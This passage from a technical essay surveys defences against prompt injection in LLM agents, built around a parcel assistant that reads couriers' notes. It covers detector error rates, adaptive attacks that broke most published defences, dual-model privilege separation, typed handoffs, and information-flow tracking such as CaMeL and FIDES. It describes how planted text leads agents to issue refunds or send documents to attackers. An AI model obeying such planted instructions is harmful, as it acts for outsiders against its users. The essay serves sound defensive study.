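A ban on listed phrases is decidable, and a finite automaton can enforce it. If the set B of forbidden strings is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a programmer could correct finitely many mistakes with a list, and the corrected guard would decide B. A guard that blocks every forbidden string therefore also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem concerns model outputs, but the same argument applies to a filter on tool outputs if any string may arrive.

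A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed probability distribution over texts, and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and blocks harmless text less often than that rate. The proof gives no method for building the guard. They also warn against applying their undecidability results directly to agents that read documents. One of those results concerns a recipient that carries out every encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory, which no agent does.

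Worst-case theorems of this kind rule out a general guarantee that a filter will sort text perfectly by meaning. They do not establish how often a particular filter on 280-character notes will be wrong.

### Filters that do less work than the model

Developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can fail. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the two kinds of prompt cannot be told apart by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

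The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. These puzzles are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation, however many machines they use. The filter's designers may query the model during training, but the filter cannot access the model's internals when it is in use.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one in their proof behaves in a contrived way. The construction also needs varied innocent prompts, and a short delivery note may not offer enough variety. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks before, which is a fair reason for caution but not evidence about any deployed filter.

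In practice, the difference in ability matters more than the cryptography. A small detector may fail to interpret text that a large model interprets correctly. The shop could use a filter as capable as the assistant, but it would have to pay for two capable models and protect the filter from the same notes.

### Detectors as approximate recognisers

An injection detector is usually a model trained or instructed to sort text into clean and injected. It can be treated as a recogniser that misses some injections and flags some clean text. Many detectors produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold for rejection. A stricter threshold misses fewer injections but flags more clean text.

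Chen and colleagues measured both errors on 9,175 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair were the same except that one contained an injection, so a detector couldn't do well just by learning which topics attackers prefer. The results below are for HTML pages. The miss rates follow from the published accuracy figures, since half the pages contained injections.

| Detector | Injected pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
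|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for the job | about 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, given a detection prompt | about 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given a detection prompt | about 20% | 4.0% |

The small detector had the advantage of training on other pairs from the same collection. It was less accurate on other formats, and flagged 7.4% of the clean pages after the researchers converted them to Markdown.

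Even a false-positive rate of 1.4% produces many false alarms per injection if injections are rare. Khodayari and Acharya found an injection on about one page in 124,000 in their crawl of the public web. At that frequency, the small detector would flag roughly 1,700 clean pages for each injected one. The true number may be lower, because the benchmark's clean pages are copies of pages that had contained injections and may look more suspicious than an average page. An agent that attackers target would also encounter injections more often.

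The harm from a false alarm depends on the task. The parcel assistant can drop a suspicious note and still tell the customer the parcel's status, but a browsing agent may have nothing left to work with if a detector removes a page. In tests by Wang and colleagues with no attack present, an existing detector called PIGuard reduced the proportion of tasks that a web agent completed from 99% to 8% on one benchmark, but only from 73% to 71% on another.

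AgentWatcher did better in the same tests. On the second benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, and the agent still completed 71% of its tasks. The tests used standard attacks from existing benchmarks, whereas a real attacker can change the text after an attack fails.

### Results under adaptive testing

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table gives the results for the defences most relevant to tool outputs.

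| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | special delimiters and instructions about them | above 95% |
| StruQ | training the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% of the cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | training the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | separate detectors | above 90% |
| PIGuard | separate detector | 71% |

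Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks on a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Human competitors, more than 500 in all, also broke every defence they faced.

These conditions were harsh because the automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a courier could not. The researchers also tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the figures don't show which is best. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks as part of a larger defence.

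Newer models resist fixed attacks well but remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues tested seven agents against injections taken from real websites. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the text after each failure, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. These lower figures are more relevant to a shop worried about refunds.

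Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). They report that attacks carried over from the public competition described earlier now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger automated attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, which could reliably get even models previously considered robust to follow instructions in tool outputs. Every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

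The test measured whether a model respects the source of an instruction, separately from whether it recognises danger. The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data while the user was booking a tutor. A model might more readily refuse a harmful call, such as a fraudulent refund. The Gemini models also ran without the external protections that Google can add.

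Some detectors have held up better in their developers' own tests. *AlignSentinel* (2026), for example, reports only a slight rise in missed injections under adaptive attack. This is encouraging, but the record of the twelve earlier defences is a good reason to wait for outsiders to test it.

A check on form can do much better when the goal is to block known text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks meant to make a model disclose confidential text. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. Ordinary code can search a reply for known text without judging what the reply means, but no similar search would find every note that leads to a refund.

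### Building the boundary into the model

Instead of filtering the note, developers can try to make the model treat it only as data, most simply by putting reserved delimiters around it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) objects that an outsider can include the same markers in their text. This is true of markers made of ordinary characters, but software can keep outside text from being converted into reserved tokens. Even a marker that nobody can forge doesn't enforce a boundary. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of the text often affected the model more than the correct tags did.

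StruQ and MetaSecAlign also train the model to ignore instructions planted in the data part of many training examples. The adaptive tests showed that a model can learn to resist the attacks in its training examples without learning to resist others. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same happened in image recognition. Training gave meaningful protection there only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and only against the kinds of attack it generated.

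Pant and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Suppose an ideal observer sees a model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal observer is wrong 5% of the time. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while there are endless ways to express the same content, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour everywhere.

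The paper's conclusion about guarantees is sound, but its claim that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside such a model goes further than the proof. The paper assumes, with some supporting measurements, that the representations overlap deep inside the model, and the absence of a guarantee doesn't mean that a given model will fail. The property it studies is also not enough to make a model safe, since it only requires that the model's decisions stay the same when someone rewrites the same content in another form. An assistant that issued a refund whenever a courier asked, in any wording, would have this property but would be unsafe for the shop to use.

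Pant and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to models whose architecture enforces the separation between instructions and data. ASIDE, an early attempt at this, gives the same token a different embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) in an instruction than in data. The difference is present from the first layer onwards, and an outsider can't alter it by typing different text. Pant and colleagues consider this the kind of separation their result requires.

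ASIDE secures the label that marks text as data, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in that text. The assistant has to read the courier's note to answer the customer, so information from the note must still reach the computation that chooses the next word or tool call. Training still determines whether the model obeys an instruction it has correctly labelled as data. An architecture could block all influence of the note on tool calls, but then the assistant could not use the note to decide, for example, whether to look up a second parcel.

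None of these methods recognises input in the langsec sense. The parcel recogniser rejects every note of 281 characters, however much time the attacker has, and a programmer can prove this once by examining the grammar and the code. An attack success rate of 1% describes the attacks tried on one version of a model. It doesn't show which notes are safe, and it can rise as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

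### When a small error rate is acceptable

People routinely read untrusted prose without checking it against a grammar. A clerk at the depot may read hundreds of notes, some of them misleading, and businesses accept that clerks sometimes make mistakes. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the company's long-term goal was for users to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but he also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

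Willison quotes Stuckey's statement and replies that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He adds that a colleague who abuses someone's trust faces consequences, whereas software cannot be held accountable. A text that fools one copy of an agent may also fool thousands of identical copies, while clerks differ from one another and talk about suspicious cases. Businesses also limit what a deceived clerk can do, for example by requiring a manager to approve large refunds. The comparison with people therefore supports tolerating an agent's errors mainly where the agent is similarly limited.

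Whether 99% is good enough depends on the loss. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that an attacker is behind the use, σ is the probability that the attack succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one parcel lookup in 10,000 involves a hostile note, 1% of those notes work, and each success costs the shop £50. The bound is £50 per million lookups, which most shops would accept. If a working text becomes public, so that one lookup in 100 involves a hostile note and half of those notes work, the bound rises to £250,000 per million lookups, even if the detector and the model have not changed.

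Many uses have a very small λ. If an agent summarises product reviews for one reader and has no tools, an occasional bad summary does little harm, and a detector that stops common attacks is probably worth using. The same detector would be a poor reason to let an agent make bank transfers after reading strangers' emails.

Developers can also reject or remove invisible characters, a modest improvement that involves no error rate. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes some that don't appear on screen. A model may therefore read text that a human reviewer cannot see, which amounts to a parser differential between the two. The parcel grammar already excludes these characters because it allows only printable ones. A developer who doesn't want to reject the whole record can remove them first and then run the recogniser on the result. Some languages and emoji use invisible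 joining characters, so removing every one would damage some legitimate text, but an English delivery note would lose almost nothing. The check works regardless of how clever the sender is. It won't stop a courier from ordering a refund in plain English, but anyone who reviews the notes will be able to see the instruction.

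## Keeping free text away from the model that acts

A courier's note cannot persuade a model to issue a refund if that model never reads the note. A scaffold can have a second model, which has no tools, read outsiders' text in its place. This works without anyone having to tell hostile notes from harmless ones. Operating systems have used the same idea, called privilege separation, for more than twenty years to keep code that handles untrusted input away from code with full permissions.

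### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this split for language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and chooses tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, and the developer should assume that whoever wrote the text can control that model's replies. The controller is ordinary software between the two models. It runs the tools, stores untrusted results in variables, and passes only the variables' names to the privileged model.

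Suppose a customer asks the parcel assistant what the courier wrote, and the note is in Polish.

1. The privileged model requests a lookup.
2. The controller runs it, stores the note as NOTE1 and tells the privileged model that NOTE1 exists.
3. The privileged model requests a translation of NOTE1.
4. The controller sends the note to the quarantined model and stores the reply as NOTE2.
5. The privileged model writes an answer that contains the name NOTE2, and the controller replaces the name with the text when it displays the answer.

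If the note contains an instruction to issue a refund, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only produce a bad translation. When the customer asks a follow-up question, the scaffold resends the conversation, and it must send the name NOTE2 instead of the note's text to maintain the separation.

Text on the customer's screen can still do harm. Willison points out that displaying an image can leak private data, because the image's address can contain the data. The controller should therefore show links and images only from approved sites. A customer who copies the note back into the chat also defeats the separation, because the privileged model treats whatever the customer types as trusted.

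Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also limits what they can do. If the note says the parcel is waiting at another depot, the privileged model can't respond by looking up that depot's opening hours. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that its answer is one of them.

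### Four types that may cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed this kind of exception into a general method. They let the quarantined model send the privileged model four types of value:

- an integer;
- a floating-point number, which can have a fractional part;
- a boolean, which is either true or false;
- a choice from a fixed list of strings that the developer has vetted.

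The quarantined model can combine several values in a list or record, called a handoff. These values are meant to be safe because nobody can write an instruction as a number, and an outsider can't add to the developer's list of allowed strings. Other text can still be passed in a variable that the privileged model can't read.

Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three agents whose privileged model needs some information about the untrusted text. The first agent buys a product that fits a customer's request. Everything on the product page is trusted except the reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model gives each review two integer scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

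The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's replies and returns a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots. It also returns a description of the meeting in a variable. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar, then books one or proposes others. A separate model that never sees the replies writes the outgoing emails.

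The bug-fixing agent needs much more information. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code, and returns the kind of bug (one of about fifty), the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious regions. Each region has a file number, first and last line numbers, and a role such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior". A planner that has not read the report writes three plans in ordinary prose. A quarantined judge that has read the report then returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model works from that plan and the list of regions.

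| Agent | Model | Test cases | Tasks completed without / with the defence | Attacks that succeeded without / with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shopping | GPT-4o | 500 | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| calendar | GPT-4o | 100 | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 180 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The gains in the first two rows amount to three purchases and one meeting, so they show only that the defence did not measurably reduce performance on those tasks. But the bug-fixing agent solved 42 fewer problems with the defence. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the role that ordinary language plays in bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to find a handoff that worked for this agent.

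Each agent faced a single fixed injection text. That would be weak evidence that a detector works, but here the zeros mainly confirm that the code matches the design, in which no sentence written by an outsider reaches the privileged model. The design still depends on what the developer trusts. For example, the scaffold converts each file number into a file path before the privileged model sees it, and because a path is text, this is safe only if outsiders can't name files in the repository.

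### A small language with a model as translator

A handoff follows the langsec rule of a minimal input language. Its schema describes every message that the quarantined model may send, and the scaffold can check the whole message before the privileged model reads any of it. The parcel recogniser checks a note exactly as the courier wrote it, whereas here the quarantined model translates the text into the minimal language and the scaffold checks the translation. The scaffold can therefore reject any message outside the schema even if an outsider completely controls the quarantined model, but a message that passes may still be a wrong translation.

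If a field can hold N different values, an outsider who controls it can send at most log₂ N bits of information through it.

- Status and days late allow 5 × 61 = 305 combinations, and log₂ 305 ≈ 8.3 bits.
- A note of 280 characters, each one of 95, carries 280 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,840 bits.

Suppose the shop has a quarantined model sort each note into one of five categories: left with a neighbour, left in a safe place, held at a depot, damaged, or other. The record then has 305 × 5 = 1,525 possible values, or about 10.6 bits. For a given question, a developer could test the assistant's response to all of them, which nobody could do with the notes.

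These figures depend on limits that the type names don't specify. Jacob and colleagues' table of types allows integers of any size. Two decimal digits are enough to number 95 characters, so a 560-digit integer could encode an entire parcel note. A 64-bit integer has room for only nine characters, and an integer from 0 to 60 has room for less than one. Lists need limits for the same reason. With nine one-hour slots a day, the calendar agent's fixed choice has 63 options and carries about 6 bits, so a list of 308 slots could carry as much as the note. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent such encodings. An attacker would also have to get the privileged model to decode the numbers, and the handoff has no room for that instruction, so the cap is an extra precaution that has little downside.

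A structured format alone does not limit what text reaches the model that acts, because a JSON field that accepts any string can hold anything the original text could. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that reads untrusted text and passes a JSON summary to a second agent with tools. Injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. None of the tested attacks then succeeded, but the tests did not include attacks designed to survive summarising.

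### Well-formed lies

An outsider who can't give orders through a narrow type can still use it to lie. If the shop automatically refunds damaged parcels, a courier can cause a refund by getting "damaged" chosen from the five categories, even though that choice carries less than three bits. The shop would have the same problem if couriers picked the category from a menu themselves. It could ask for a photograph or send such refunds to a member of staff.

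The courier still has much less control. Before, the courier could write a note to try to trigger any tool call the assistant could make. Now the note can affect only the decisions that the developer has connected to one field. The developer designed all of those transitions, so the third condition for a weird machine, an unintended transition, no longer holds.

In the shopping agent, a developer can reduce the effect of false values by using a median. A single dishonest review barely moves the median, but a seller who writes more than half of the reviews controls it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

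### Following data to the tool call

Some values that an agent needs, such as an email address, don't fit any of the four types. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap in the dual-model pattern that researchers at Google DeepMind found. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. Anyone who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address, and the document goes there. A format check would not catch the change because the new address is well formed, and the attack works even though the privileged model never reads the notes.

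CaMeL, the DeepMind team's answer, tracks where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before seeing any tool output. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before the program sends an email, a policy checks the tags on the recipient's address. If the address came from the notes and isn't already trusted, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

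Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keep the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data a label ℓ. If z depends on x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ combines two labels into the more restrictive result. Anything computed partly from untrusted data is therefore untrusted. FIDES hides the untrusted fields of a tool output in variables and shows the privileged model the rest. The model can ask a quarantined model about a hidden field and specify the type of the answer. Labels can record that type too, so a policy may accept an untrusted boolean where it would refuse an untrusted string.

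The privileged model can also read a hidden field, but doing so makes its whole context untrusted, and policies can then block consequential tools. This applies David C's rule that a model should lose privileges when it reads a stranger's text.

CaMeL and FIDES build the separation into the system. LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed, lets programmers write it themselves. A program can copy the current conversation, clear the copy, have a model read untrusted text there, and discard the copy. An instruction called "endorse" relabels a value as trusted. In one example, a program has a model sort an email into one of n categories and endorses the category, which limits the sender's influence to log₂ n bits.

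Their agent, Randori, has a model write a program in this language for each request. Programs often fail at first, and to repair them the model would have to read error messages that can contain untrusted text. Randori avoids this by testing and repairing the program on an artificial copy of the world, and runs it on real data only once it works.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, places the check immediately before a tool runs. The model may read and propose anything, but a gate written in ordinary code checks whether the source of each protected argument had the authority to set it. For example, the log of a failed test may supply the path of a file to edit, once trusted code has confirmed that the policy allows that path. The same log may not be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved, even if it contains the word "approved".

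Santos-Grueiro calls this kind of checked value a typed release, and each release is valid for only one argument. For commands and code changes, the policy must authorise the exact effect. Each call also uses up a permission, so an outsider's text can't make the agent repeat the call.

Another option is to check the program before it runs. In *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues have the agent write its actions in Scala 3, a programming language whose type system can track which parts of a program may use which tools. The compiler rejects a program that could leak classified data.

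### What the guarantees depend on

CaMeL prevents an outsider's text from adding steps to the program, and from reaching a guarded argument unless a policy allows it. This protection holds only if the policies are right and the interpreter tracks every flow of data. Garby and colleagues found flows that it misses. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the change happens. Otherwise the label stays public, even though the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The loop that retries failed programs also runs outside the interpreter, so an attacker could learn one bit per attempt from whether a policy blocked the program. CaMeL has no proof that would have exposed such gaps.

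Garby and colleagues also saw CaMeL's separation fail with its policies turned off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and carried out the instructions in the file. This program was an interpreter with the file as its input, so the file's author could choose the tool calls even though the privileged model had never read the file. When the policies were on, they stopped every attack in the runs that completed.

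Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, assuming that the model always gives the same output for the same input. This property prevents secret data from flowing directly into public places, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. A stricter guarantee would forbid nearly all public actions after the agent had read anything secret. They also assume that the labels are correct. In their tests, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. No attack got past the policies when they were on, but an ordinary developer has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

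The machine-checked proofs for LLMbda assume that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. If a program contains no endorsements, the guarantee holds even when an outsider completely controls the model. In Randori, though, the model writes the endorsements into the program before it receives outside data.

In 1,296 attacked runs, two attacks succeeded, both in the same case. The user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The same kind of attack had succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' tests. Tracking probably couldn't prevent it without blocking the task, because the user had told the agent to follow the file when making the payment.

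Santos-Grueiro's gate requires the most handwritten material. Someone has to classify every argument of every tool, write code to validate the typed releases, and make sure no tool can run without passing the gate. An audit of Santos-Grueiro's own policies for 24 tools and similar endpoints, with 149 fields in total, found 18 problems, such as approvals written in natural language and typed releases with no limit on where they could be used. Half were of high severity. Santos-Grueiro also recommends reviewing policies that other people write.

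Developers may also prove a property of one version of a system and test another. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) openly distinguishes the two. The certified version preserves the data separation that the theorem requires. The tested version could restore a call that one check had blocked, and it lost at most three percentage points of utility. That figure does not measure the certified version's loss of utility.

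### What the defences cost

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Several evaluations found that CaMeL causes a large loss of utility there, though *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the effect as comparatively modest. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed 30.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without a defence. They reduced the number of retries to save computation, which lowered CaMeL's score by about four points. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and had the largest loss of utility on four of five models.

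CaMeL's policies account for much of its loss in completed tasks. When Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% with policies off and 37.5% with them on. Randori completed 75% with its checks always on. With only 16 tasks, each run three times, these percentages are uncertain by about 20 points or more. The gap between Randori and CaMeL with policies is clearer in the larger set of attacked runs, where Randori completed 65% and CaMeL 30%. When the researchers stopped Randori from endorsing anything, its completion rate fell by 10 to 12 points on the two models they tested this way.

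CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent, and let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, the simpler defence that paper proposes, let none through, completed about as many tasks and used 17,100 tokens. Much of CaMeL's token use therefore comes from its own design.

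*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on 17 computer-use tasks.

A weaker defence can be the better choice if attacks do little damage. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 7.5% against PromptArmor and 2.5% against CaMeL. PromptArmor gives no guarantee comparable to CaMeL's, but it completed 90% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 27.5%. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, however, and adaptive attackers have broken most detectors tested against them.

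Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return, and the results for FIDES show where the losses occur. The table compares FIDES, with its policies enabled, to an ordinary agent that has none. Both use GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Share that depends on tool outputs | Completed by an ordinary agent | Completed by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
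| office work | 5% | 75% | 59% |
| travel | 10% | 70% | 41% |
| messaging | 43% | 93% | 48% |
| banking | 44% | 99% | 53% |

FIDES lost about 46 points on the two sets with many dependent tasks, and 16 and 29 on the others. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o often confusing the names of variables, rather than from the security measures. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

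Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, object to such comparisons in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). In practice, an agent without these guarantees often asks a person to approve each important action, and benchmarks don't count the approvals. A system that tracks data needs approval only when a policy check fails. On AgentDojo, even a basic version cut approvals by up to a factor of 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

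They also let the user endorse a whole piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This saves time, but a user who only skims the email also endorses anything hidden in it. Approving ten actions one by one is not much safer if the user clicks through them without reading, a habit that Willison expected users to develop.

The objection is fair for agents that would otherwise ask constantly. It does not help with a task the user expects to run overnight, or one that no policy can safely allow.

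### Provenance still needs recognition

Provenance tracking works without a grammar when the agent only has to pass text along. For example, when the agent forwards a customer's message to the depot, the scaffold can label the whole message as untrusted without parsing it. For most other purposes, a system that tracks sources also has to recognise formats.

Labels are most useful when they apply to separate fields. In the parcel record, the status and the number of days can have the carrier's label, while the note has the courier's. If the server sent one sentence with all three, the scaffold would have to label the whole sentence as untrusted, and the privileged model would lose the status as well as the note. Most of the popular MCP servers in the survey described earlier send only text. CaMeL's privileged model also has to name the fields its program will use when it writes the program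 in advance, so the developer must know the output's format before the tool runs.

Recognition matters again when untrusted data has to affect a decision. FIDES can restrict the answer to a type, LLMbda programs can endorse a small set of categories, and Santos-Grueiro's gate requires code that validates each typed release. Without typed releases, the gate would still be secure, but the agent could no longer learn from the failed test's log which file to edit. In each case, someone has to define a small set of acceptable values and check that each value belongs to it, as langsec recommends.

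Recognition needs provenance just as much. Santos-Grueiro compared the gate with ordinary schema checking on 192 constructed cases in which an outsider's text tried to set a protected argument. An unauthorised action ran in every case with the schema alone, because the outsider's values had the right form, and in none with the gate. A schema can check that "lost" is a permitted status, but not whether it came from the carrier's software or from a courier.

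A sensible combination for the parcel shop would be to recognise the record, label its fields by source, and let only the carrier's fields lead to a refund. The customer can still read the note without the privileged model having to read it.

### Tasks that depend on what the text says

This combination suits the shop because the assistant rarely has to act on what the note says. Summarising also works fairly well with the models separated. A quarantined model can read fifty articles and write a summary for the user. A hostile article may distort the summary, but it can't trigger a tool. Separation is much more limiting for research in which each article suggests the next search, because what the agent should do next depends on sentences that the privileged model can't read. The developer can offer a list of possible next steps, but the useful step may not be on it.

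Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in free text, such as several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, which ask it to read a file and do what it says. FIDES fails most of these tasks by design. Santos-Grueiro's repository tests show a milder version of the same problem. Of 400 runs, 231 completed the task safely and none let an unauthorised action through, but 61 stopped because nothing had authorised the proposed change.

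Coding tasks provide the clearest comparison, because researchers have tested several designs on similar bug reports with the same model, GPT-5.2. Hu and colleagues tested an agent whose privileged half received nothing from the bug report, and it solved none of 232 problems. An agent using the typed handoffs of Jacob and colleagues solved 45% of an overlapping set. Hu and colleagues then let the quarantined half send hints in ordinary language, at most 100 characters per step. This agent, called Twin Agent, solved 62.5%, about the same as an unprotected agent (61.2%), at roughly twice the cost.

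A 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits, much less than a parcel note but far more than any single typed value. It is also long enough to contain an instruction. Hu and colleagues keep hints short because attacks on strong models tend to be long, and they screen each hint with a detector. Fixed attacks never succeeded in their coding tests. An adaptive attack took complete control of the quarantined half and caused a harmful action in 11 of the 232 runs (4.7%). None of the 11 caused a harmful action again in five repeats each, so the attacker could not rely on them. Raising the length limit let the agent solve more problems but also made attacks on the privileged half succeed more often.

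Hu and colleagues say their design has no formal guarantee. Jacob and colleagues can say in advance which messages could reach the privileged model, but their agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than an unprotected one.
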